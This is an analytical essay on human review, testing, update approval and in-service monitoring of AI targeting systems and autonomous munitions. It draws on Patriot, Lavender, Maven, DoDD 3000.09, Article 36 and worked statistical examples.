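Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Friendly aircraft were therefore the targets in two of 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated and called Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles, but criticised how the Army had used it. The 40 American batteries were highly automated, and MIT Technology Review quotes the board's finding that the "operating protocol was largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the system. SpaceNews reports that the board thought crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

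But the Army had not prepared its crews for that role. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. The officers' ability to track friendly and enemy aircraft had deteriorated.

The crew that shot down the Tornado also had little time to decide, about one minute according to the British accident summary. That is several times longer than the 7 or 10 seconds in the aircraft-recognition experiments, but the crew had almost nothing to check the computer's label against. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, and Patriot could not properly combine its own radar picture with data from other sensors. Even ten minutes would not have helped much unless the crew could also have called someone who knew where the Tornado was.

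CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Blaming the crews' automation bias would leave out the people who wrote the protocol, chose the training and left a known weakness in place. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board was "puzzled" that no one had robustly fixed the identification problem.

### Lavender in Gaza

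In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* on a program called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The officers knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, a figure that, according to the report, came from a manual check of several hundred cases.

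The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the controversy to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Mako and Al-Thani, by contrast, repeat the claim that reviewers often approved Lavender's recommendations too quickly to weigh them.

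The public evidence cannot settle this. An anonymous officer's account may be true of his own work but not of every unit, and a rule requiring an independent examination does not prove that busy analysts carried one out. Records of how long each review took and what the analyst opened would help, but Israel has not published any.

If the officer's account is accurate, what the analysts checked was an even bigger problem than how long they spent checking. Confirming that a target is a man can catch a woman the software marked by mistake, but not a man who isn't a fighter. An analyst could spend an hour confirming the sex of each target and still miss most of the errors. If a 10% error rate had applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 would have been listed wrongly, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it.

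The explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer raises a separate difficulty for systems that change. If a commander lowers the score at which the software marks someone as a suspect, it will mark more people, and usually a larger share of them wrongly, even if nobody retrains the model. An analyst who does not know the threshold has changed may keep treating a marked name as seriously as before.

### The war with Iran in 2026

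The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in its war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had taken before. They consider it key to American forces attacking thousands of targets in a short time.

These reports describe how many targets the forces attacked and how quickly information moved, but not how anyone reviewed each target. ARI says it remains unclear whether analysts had the ability and capacity to assess the recommendations and intervene. In March 2026 a group of US senators wrote to the defence secretary to ask about the bombing of the girls' school and other civilian casualties. No public source gives the average review time, the share of recommendations officers rejected, or the number of reviewers.

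A large number of targets does not by itself prove that review was superficial. Suppose a force attacks 2,000 targets in a day. One hundred officers working 10 hours each could spend half an hour on every target, while 20 officers could spend only 6 minutes. A staff of 20 is plausible. According to Kahn and colleagues, before the war 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the same small staff also has to review far more recommendations, each one gets less attention.

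### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose the planning aid recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who reviews them all and catches half of the errors still approves 50 wrong targets, and the headquarters could truthfully report that an officer had examined every target.

The result depends heavily on review time. Suppose reviewers find half of the remaining errors in every 5 minutes of checking. This rate is invented, but it reflects how reviewers usually find the easiest mistakes first.

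| Time per recommendation | Total reviewing time | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 5 | 95 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 50 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 75 | 25 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 94 | 6 |

The last two rows are optimistic, because a reviewer cannot detect some errors from the evidence they can open. If the only image of a building is three years old, a reviewer who studies it for another 10 minutes still will not learn that the building is now a clinic.

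Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. Participants in Pearson and colleagues' study followed 43% of wrong prompts and rejected 24% of correct ones. At those rates, officers would approve 43 of the 100 wrong recommendations and reject 218 of the 900 correct ones. Real officers might do better because they know their subject, or worse because Pearson's guidance was wrong half the time, which gave participants more reason to be wary.

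An update can change the result even if the officers work as before. Suppose 80 of the original 100 errors are farm sheds that the software mistakes for vehicle depots. The officers know this weakness and catch 60% of these errors. The other 20 are bus garages, which are harder to recognise, and the officers catch only 10%. In total, they catch 48 + 2 = 50 errors and approve the other 50.

Engineers then retrain the model, and the total falls to 80 errors, of which 10 are sheds and 70 are bus garages. The officers now catch 13 errors (6 sheds and 7 garages) and approve the other 67. The new version is more accurate, but the officers approve more of its errors than before because they are still looking for the old kind.

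### Why experience with an old version can mislead

In this example, the officers' experience helped them until the update, then led them to focus on the wrong buildings. Experience can also make people trust the software too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

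Expertise therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. The radiologists did not know that the system's reliability had changed. An officer who has watched a planning aid perform well for a month is in much the same position after an update, unless someone explains what is different.

People can become less careful about checking software when it is highly accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking less carefully may be a reasonable way to save effort when errors are rare and do little harm, but in targeting even a rare error can kill civilians.

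People can also keep making an old version's mistakes after the software has stopped making them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that misclassified one type, then continued without it. The researchers expected them to repeat the AI's errors, as participants in an earlier study had. Similarly, an analyst who has spent months with a biased recogniser might reject a new version's correct answer because it conflicts with what they learned from the old one.

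Describing a system as tested can also lead people to rely on it without good reason. The West Point cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the description said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6% when it said the adviser was still being tested. Relying more on a tested system is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers chose the right and wrong advice at random, so the description gave no information about which advice to follow. If an army loaded an untested version and left "extensively tested" on the screen, it would encourage the same response without any basis for it.

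A successful update can also cause the opposite error. In DASH 2, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Officers used to rejecting 3 in 10 recommendations might keep doing so and discard many good plans.

### What might make review better

Some evidence supports *training*. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduces how much of the AI's bias people pick up. But cadets differ from the public in more than their training, so the cadet study cannot show that training made the difference. A general warning also does not identify the errors a new version makes. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs push users to verify a recommendation independently. Before each release of the planning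 aid, a short session could show officers real examples of the new errors, such as the bus garages, and the evidence that exposes them.

*Displayed uncertainty* has only indirect support. People respond to information about an adviser's reliability, but participants in the aircraft experiments received a general description of the adviser, not a separate score for each recommendation. Such scores might direct officers to doubtful cases and save time on the rest. They would do harm if they showed high confidence in wrong recommendations, as often happens with recognisers in unfamiliar surroundings, because officers would then spend the least time on the most dangerous recommendations.

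*A minimum review time* is easy to enforce, since the software can keep the approval button inactive until the time has passed. ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. That might stop someone from pressing the button reflexively, but it is a quarter of the time that the officer in the Lavender report described. None of the experiments here tested a minimum. With a minimum alone, officers may just wait for the button to become active. For a planning aid, an army would do better to measure how long officers need to open and compare the evidence, and to limit the number of recommendations accordingly.

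*A second reviewer* who caught half of the errors the first officer missed would reduce the remaining errors in the original example from 50 to 25. That is unlikely if both officers have the same habits. After the update, a second officer who also caught 60% of the sheds and 10% of the bus garages would find only about 9 of the 67 remaining errors. The second officer should therefore work from different evidence, preferably without seeing the software's answer or the first officer's decision. This recommendation is a reasonable inference from how people respond to advice, but none of these studies tested it.

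*Rejection rates* are easy to record but, on their own, are a poor measure of how well reviewers judge recommendations. In the original example, a reviewer who correctly rejects 50 of the 1,000 recommendations has a rejection rate of 5%. A reviewer who rejects 50 at random has the same rate but catches only about 5 of the 100 bad recommendations. A falling rate could mean that the software has improved or that the officers have stopped checking. A sudden change after an update is still a good reason to investigate.

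*Planted test cases* can resolve that ambiguity. The army inserts recommendations it knows are wrong and counts how many the officers reject. The experiments used much the same method, so there is strong evidence that planted errors can measure automation bias. There is no comparable evidence here that they make people more careful. The software must withdraw every planted target before it reaches a firing unit, even if an officer has approved it.

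A handful of cases would not be enough. If officers reject 10 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If they reject 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Reviewing 100 cases at 5 minutes each takes a little over 8 hours, so an army could do it for every significant update. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the new version makes. If the test contains mostly farm sheds but the new version wrongly recommends bus garages, officers could score very well and still approve the garages.

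## Testing the system, approving its updates and watching it in service

Some errors get past even well-prepared reviewers, and nobody reviews the munition's choice of target, so the army needs to know how many errors each version of the software still makes when it leaves the rear base. The army has to measure this before it first approves the weapon, work out how much of the measurement still applies after an update, and watch in service for signs that the measurement was wrong.

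### What a first approval needs

The American rules give a fairly complete list of the evidence. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the second stage they check, among other things, that:

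- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including things an enemy might do to defeat it
- commanders and operators have the controls and training to exercise judgement over its use
- engineers have protected it against tampering and cyberattack
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, its input data and the way people use it
- lawyers have completed a legal review
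- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A weapon that nobody could update would fail the directive's reprogramming check. The directive therefore treats the ability to change software as a safety feature, although each change also weakens the evidence that supported the original approval.

The table shows how much of that evidence would survive a new recogniser in the invented munition.

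| Evidence at first approval | After a new recogniser |
|---|---|
| Flight, fuse and warhead tests | Still valid |
| Tests of the timer and the boundary | Still valid if they run on separate hardware |
| Error rates on labelled images | Not valid: they describe the old version |
| Live flights of the whole weapon | Partly valid: a slower recogniser may start the dive later |
| Exercises with commanders and crews | Valid until the new version makes different mistakes |
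| Legal review | Valid if the facts it relied on are still true |

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It binds the protocol's more than 170 parties. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties, though the American directive requires legal reviews as national policy. In a 2006 guide to these reviews, the ICRC said the duty arguably applies to every state, because a state that never examines its weapons cannot be sure of using them lawfully.

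Reviewers usually check first whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, then whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering and whether users can direct it at a specific military target. They can answer the last question for a rifle without knowing much about the soldier who will fire it. The munition's recogniser, however, takes over part of the soldier's task of distinguishing targets from civilians, so reviewers need to know its error rates and where testers measured them. They can approve the weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns.

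No outside body checks the result of a state's legal review, and Article 36 does not oblige the state to publish it. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS only encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The draft also lists legal reviews among the measures that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation, and asked the group to delete the wording that presents the measures as additional to legal obligations, so that the list could become the basis for binding rules.

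Article 36 does not mention modifications. The ICRC's guide covers weapons modified after passing a review, the UN draft covers modifications with a significant impact on targeting or effects, and the American directive requires legal reviews of modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. None of them gives a numerical threshold for deciding whether an updated recogniser needs legal review.

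In the first review, the reviewers could list the facts their conclusion depends on, such as an error rate below 0.002 for civilian vehicles, use in open farmland, and armoured vehicles as the only targets. An update would require a new review only if a check found that one of these facts was no longer true. This way, lawyers would decide which changes count as significant before anyone was in a hurry to use the new version.

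### American and British rules on retesting

Section 3 of the directive applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those that do not need senior approval. After the first round of operational testing, any change must be verified and tested to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible, and they must look for new "operating states", which the directive defines as variables or vectors that reflect the system's status. Each new or revised state needs additional tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

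The Congressional Research Service reads Section 3 as requiring new tests after changes due to machine learning. This can be disputed because Section 3 does not mention machine learning, but it fits the purpose of the rules better than a narrower reading. An engineer could defend the narrower reading by arguing that a new recogniser needs very little testing, since the munition has the same states as before (searching, diving, disarmed) and the timer and other safety features still work. But the stated purpose of the testing is to ensure that weapons function as anticipated, and the services must also monitor whether changes call for more tests to prevent unintended engagements. A recogniser that attacks more tractors than the last one is such a change.

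A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are large enough to put it outside the earlier approval. A single weekly update would seldom do this, but moving the weapon from farmland to a town might, even if its software stayed the same.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the approvals and the section that describes them, but not the testing duties in Section 3. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver.

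Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal to write the review process into law, set testing criteria and require records of the data and logic behind target selection. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, a Senate bill from June 2026, would require the Pentagon's chief operational tester to publish standards for AI components in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines perform together. Public benchmarks would let outsiders judge whether a test was demanding, which they can rarely do now.

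The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets requirements for quality, safety, security and assurance, along with others that apply throughout a system's life, so a project team's duties do not end with the first approval. The second part is a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. According to *Supporting Resources*, a guide made with Dstl, the toolkit is not available to the public, so outsiders cannot easily check how the ministry would assess the risk of an update. A 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, whose abstract is on PulseAugur, discusses the practical challenges of applying the first part.

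Boardman and McNeish also want a new assessment whenever an army joins systems together, and monitoring for unwanted behaviour that appears only in the combination, which tests of single systems would miss. For instance, if the munition began to take its search area from a planning program, both could pass their own tests and still send attacks to the wrong place when used together.

### How many trials are enough

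Suppose the army will accept an error rate of at most 0.002, meaning that the recogniser treats no more than 1 in 500 civilian vehicles as targets. Testers show it *n* different civilian vehicles, and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials falls to 5%. For small error rates, this limit is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lowering the limit to 0.002 therefore takes about 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 trials without an error.

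A single error in 1,500 trials raises the upper limit to about 0.0032, and the version fails. Even a recogniser with a true error rate of 0.001, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test is fairer. With about 3,150 trials, testers can allow two errors and still keep the upper limit at 0.002, which raises the same recogniser's chance of passing to 39%.

Testing gives much weaker assurance for rare objects. If the army can find pictures of only 100 different armoured ambulances, a perfect score shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%. Computer-generated images would allow more trials, but they would partly test how well the recogniser handles computer graphics.

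#### Trials that resemble each other

The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose the 1,500 images come from videos of 50 tractors, with 30 frames of each. If the recogniser gets one frame of a tractor right, it will probably get the next frame right too, so the later frames add little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of images in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 30 and *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, and 1,500 images are worth about 97 independent ones. The upper limit is then 3/97, or about 0.031, which is 15 times the permitted rate.

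Testers cannot estimate *r* from a test without errors, because every result is the same. They have to estimate it from earlier versions that did make mistakes or, more cautiously, use the number of tractors instead of frames as the sample size. Readers can conclude very little from an army's report of "1,500 images, no errors" unless the army also reports how many vehicles, places and days the images came from.

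#### Carrying results over to the next version

Weekly retraining would require 1,500 new trials every week, or 78,000 a year. Adding up the results of successive versions instead is justified only if there is evidence that the versions make errors at the same rate, and retraining provides no such evidence. Suppose four weekly versions each pass 400 fresh trials without an error. From these 1,600 trials, we can infer that their *average* error rate is probably below 0.002. But the latest version has passed only 400 trials, so the upper limit on its own error rate is 3/400, or 0.0075.

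The army can, however, reuse old test images. It can run a new version on all 1,500 in minutes and get results for that version. This is the best argument for weekly updates, but it has three weaknesses. If the retraining team sees the images, it may train on them or choose versions that happen to do well on them, so a separate team should hold them and replace some each week. Summer images also become less relevant in the snow. And stored images cannot show how the whole weapon would fly, because in the air the recogniser's output affects where the camera points next.

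Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If the army tested 52 versions on fresh images and each had a true error rate of 0.002, two or three would pass by luck. A team that kept retraining until a version passed would tend to end up with one of these. The army should therefore record every attempt and treat a pass after several failures with suspicion.

### Approving changes in advance

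Medical regulators have a similar problem. Software that looks for disease in scans can improve with new data, but a full application for every new version would take far too long. In December 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. The manufacturer can then make them without applying again.

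The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts for a plan:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with criteria that the update has to meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The manufacturer must also state whether updates will go to every device or differ by location, which would matter for software tuned to one theatre.

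The boundaries West and colleagues proposed limit only what engineers may change, while an FDA plan also requires the update to meet performance criteria.

A military plan needs stricter checks after release than a medical one, for three reasons. The people who approve a weapon usually work for the ministry that wants it, while the FDA is independent of the manufacturers. An army often cannot inspect the place it has attacked, so it can't follow up on results as a hospital can with its patients. Enemies, unlike patients, also try to deceive the system, for example by repainting their equipment.

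For the invented munition, a change procedure could work as follows:

1. Before the first approval, the army lists the permitted changes. Engineers may add new images of vehicles and retrain the same type of network. They may not add target types or let the weapon learn in flight.
2. Each week, a team separate from the engineers runs *regression tests*, which check that the new version still does what earlier ones could do. It reports results for tractors, buses and ambulances separately, and compares them with the version the army originally approved.
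3. The new version flies on unarmed reconnaissance drones and records what it would have attacked, and people check each choice. By the earlier estimate of 120 civilian vehicles per search, 13 such flights would cover about 1,560. They should be over different areas, because repeated flights would mostly encounter the same parked cars.
4. A named officer outside the retraining team signs the version. Commanders receive its test results and examples of its new mistakes.
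5. A few units use it first, in places with few civilians, while the others keep the old version.
6. If an agreed warning sign appears, the army restores the previous version. This is called *rollback*, and every unit needs to have practised it.
7. A full review, including a new legal review, follows if a change is not on the list, if the error rate for any protected group exceeds its limit, or if the army wants to use the weapon in a new kind of place.

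Rollback can correct munitions in storage but not one already in the air. It also fails if the army replaced the old version because the enemy had learned to fool it. In that case the safe fallback is to stop using the weapon autonomously, so planners need another way to do its job.

#### A fighter with new software for every flight

The American X-62A shows how quickly engineers can change software when other safeguards are strong. It is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force's test pilot school flies in California. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, machine-learning programs flew the aircraft from December 2022. In September 2023 one of them fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000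 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights in less than a year.

Safety pilots were on board throughout and could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the aircraft while the AI controlled it. By then the Air Force had begun moving F-16s to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to convert them for more autonomy tests with pilots aboard.

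Twenty-one flights without an emergency are weak statistical evidence. The 3/*n* rule, though rough for so few trials, puts the upper limit on the chance of an emergency at about 14% per flight, and the flights did not all use the same software. The team could accept such weak evidence because the pilots provided protection that did not depend on the AI and the mock fights took place in controlled airspace with no live attack. The munition has no pilot, carries a live warhead and flies over unknown people. Its army could reasonably copy the X-62A's pace on the unarmed flights in step 3, but not in combat.

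### Watching the system in service

An approved version can become dangerous without any update if its surroundings change. The American directive therefore requires monitoring, but Pentagon practice appears uneven. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and six had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

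Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that should help them is understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten responsible AI posts, and that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April 2026. The council where the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

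#### Unfamiliar images and gradual drift

A recogniser trained on tanks and tractors will still output a score if the camera picks up a carnival float. Engineers can add a detector meant to flag unfamiliar images. The simplest kind flags an image when the recogniser's confidence in its best label falls below a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass.

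A simple detector that looks only at the network's top output misses many unfamiliar inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant, in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), tested this on a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes such as cars, ships and dogs. In one comparison, the simple detector missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images. Their own method, which rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters each image before scoring it, missed 4.3%. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the simple detector missed about 51% on average across six collections of unfamiliar images, while a score that uses all of the network's outputs missed 33%.

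These figures come from laboratory photographs, and an army would have to measure its own. The unfamiliar images often showed different subjects altogether, such as house numbers. A tank under a home-made cage looks much more like a familiar tank, so a detector might be more likely to miss it. Results also vary so much with the kind of unfamiliar image that the low figure of 4.3% does not mean a detector would catch nearly everything in the field.

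When the detector flags an object, it makes more sense for the munition to not attack that object and keep searching than to abort the search. At the usual setting, the detector mistakenly flags 5% of familiar objects. A munition that encounters 120 familiar vehicles and aborts at the first flag therefore has only a 0.2% chance of finishing its search.

Flags are more useful when the army adds them up. Among 1,000 familiar vehicles it would expect about 50 flags, and random variation would seldom take the number above 65. If last week's flights produced 90, something has probably changed, such as the weather or the enemy's paint. This gradual change in the inputs is called *drift*. The army cannot tell from the count whether the recogniser is making more errors. Snow might raise the count without leading to any wrongful attacks, and a new make of tractor that looks just like a tank might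 be attacked without being flagged. People still have to check a sample of the recogniser's choices against better evidence, such as reports from scouts.

#### A lost link and deactivation

If the army fits a radio link, it must also decide whether the munition should continue, keep circling, or disarm and come down when the link fails. Directive 3000.09 ties engagements to the intentions of the commander and operator, so if the commander wanted an operator to approve each dive, the munition should not attack any new target without a link.

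An enemy can cause this failure by jamming the link. If a lost link makes the munition disarm, jamming protects the enemy's tanks. If it makes the munition choose targets alone, jamming lets the enemy choose when to remove the human approval that the army's lawyers relied on. A commander who wants the munition to carry on alone should have to authorise it as an autonomous weapon before launch, with the smaller area and shorter time that this requires.

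Deactivation also has to work for a whole version. Suppose the army learns that munitions carrying the sixth recogniser attack buses. Every such munition in store then has to stay on the ground, including those held by units that are out of contact. One solution is to give each version's digital signature an expiry date, so that the munition will not launch after, say, two weeks unless someone renews the signature. But a besieged unit that cannot get a renewal might lose the use of its weapons when it needs them most, so the length of the period is a choice for commanders as well as engineers.

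#### Logs that survive the explosion

An inquiry needs to know which version was on board, who approved it, what mission parameters the commander set, what images the camera captured and how the recogniser scored them. The launching unit can keep the information that exists before launch, but the munition destroys everything it carries, so the images survive only if it sends them back before it hits. A one-way transmitter would be enough, though jamming could block it too.

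The army also has to record how each version was made. A Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. It covers AI that helps programmers write code, but a recogniser needs the same record, including its training images.

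### After something goes wrong

The UN draft requires states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to take appropriate action, but lets them choose the method. Boardman and McNeish want organisations to have a culture that supports reporting mistakes and loss of human control, so that they can deal with these problems in time. An army that investigates only possible violations would not learn from other incidents, such as the one in which the munition dived at a bus and missed.

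Suppose a munition with the sixth recogniser hits a tractor. Investigators first preserve that version and its records, then run the stored images through it again. Because the model is frozen, they can confirm whether the recogniser caused the attack or something else failed, such as the navigation. Next they run the same images through the originally approved version. If that version does not mistake the tractor for a target, the retraining probably introduced the error, and investigators must find out why the regression tests missed it. If both versions make the mistake, the original test set lacked tractors of this kind, and the first approval was weaker than it seemed.

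The investigators also have to establish what people knew. A commander who received accurate test results and chose a busy road made a different mistake from one who received test results for an older version of the system. Article 36 reviewers need the findings too, because the incident may have disproved a fact their conclusion depended on.

Meanwhile the army has to decide whether to keep flying. Suppose units have made 20 flights, each searching the small area of 2 km by 2 km for 10 minutes. At the approved error rate, the chance of a wrongful attack was 3.7% per flight, so the chance of at least one across all the flights was about 53%. One farmer's death therefore does not prove that the recogniser has become worse. Three wrongful attacks would be much stronger evidence, since the approved error rate would produce three or more only about 4% of the time. But if the army waited for that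 evidence, it would allow two more attacks on civilians.

It should therefore tighten the limits after the first wrongful attack, and loosen them only when the inquiry has found the cause. It could require a fresh check of the area before every launch, keep the munition away from roads, or go back to the previous version. If a wrongful attack in 20 flights was 53% likely all along, the people who approved the weapon either accepted that risk or never calculated it.

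### Too slow for war

Many officers would object that regression tests take too long when an enemy changes tactics every few weeks. A recogniser that misses the latest camouflage may get soldiers killed, and it may also endanger civilians if the newer version would have made fewer mistakes. Delaying an update is therefore a risk too, though approval officials are seldom blamed for it.

The Pentagon has begun to write this view into its rules for weapons that shoot down drones. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a Pentagon release on a memorandum about approvals. Under the memorandum, approval authorities are to treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions. Lawyers should generally complete legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the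 necessary information. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the matter goes to the defense secretary's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November.

Even under this memorandum, the services can skip a repeat weapons safety review only if the system, configuration and use are the same and no material change has created a new risk. A retrained recogniser may well count as a new configuration. Counter-drone weapons are also an easier case than the munition, because their intended targets are usually unmanned aircraft.

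The best reply to the objection is that most of the work takes place before the urgent update arrives. Once the army has set its permitted changes, test images and limits, a computer that handles 10 images a second can test the new version on the 1,500 stored images in two and a half minutes. If the new version marks 300 objects as targets, people who spend a minute on each can check them in five hours. Thirteen unarmed flights of half an hour take six and a half hours with one drone and about two with four. All of this fits within the 24 to 72 hours that West and colleagues want for Australian updates. A failed update also harms the army's own operations, because it can send a munition into a tractor instead of a tank.

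The reply does not cover every case. It takes more than a day to find 1,500 independent examples of something that first appeared at the front this morning, and a change outside the approved list needs lawyers and a full review. Commanders have good reason to accept a shorter test when a mistake would do little harm and delay would do a lot, as with a gun that protects a ship from a new type of drone. Until the test results for the munition arrive, they can use the new version only where scouts have just checked and found no civilians, and use other weapons elsewhere.
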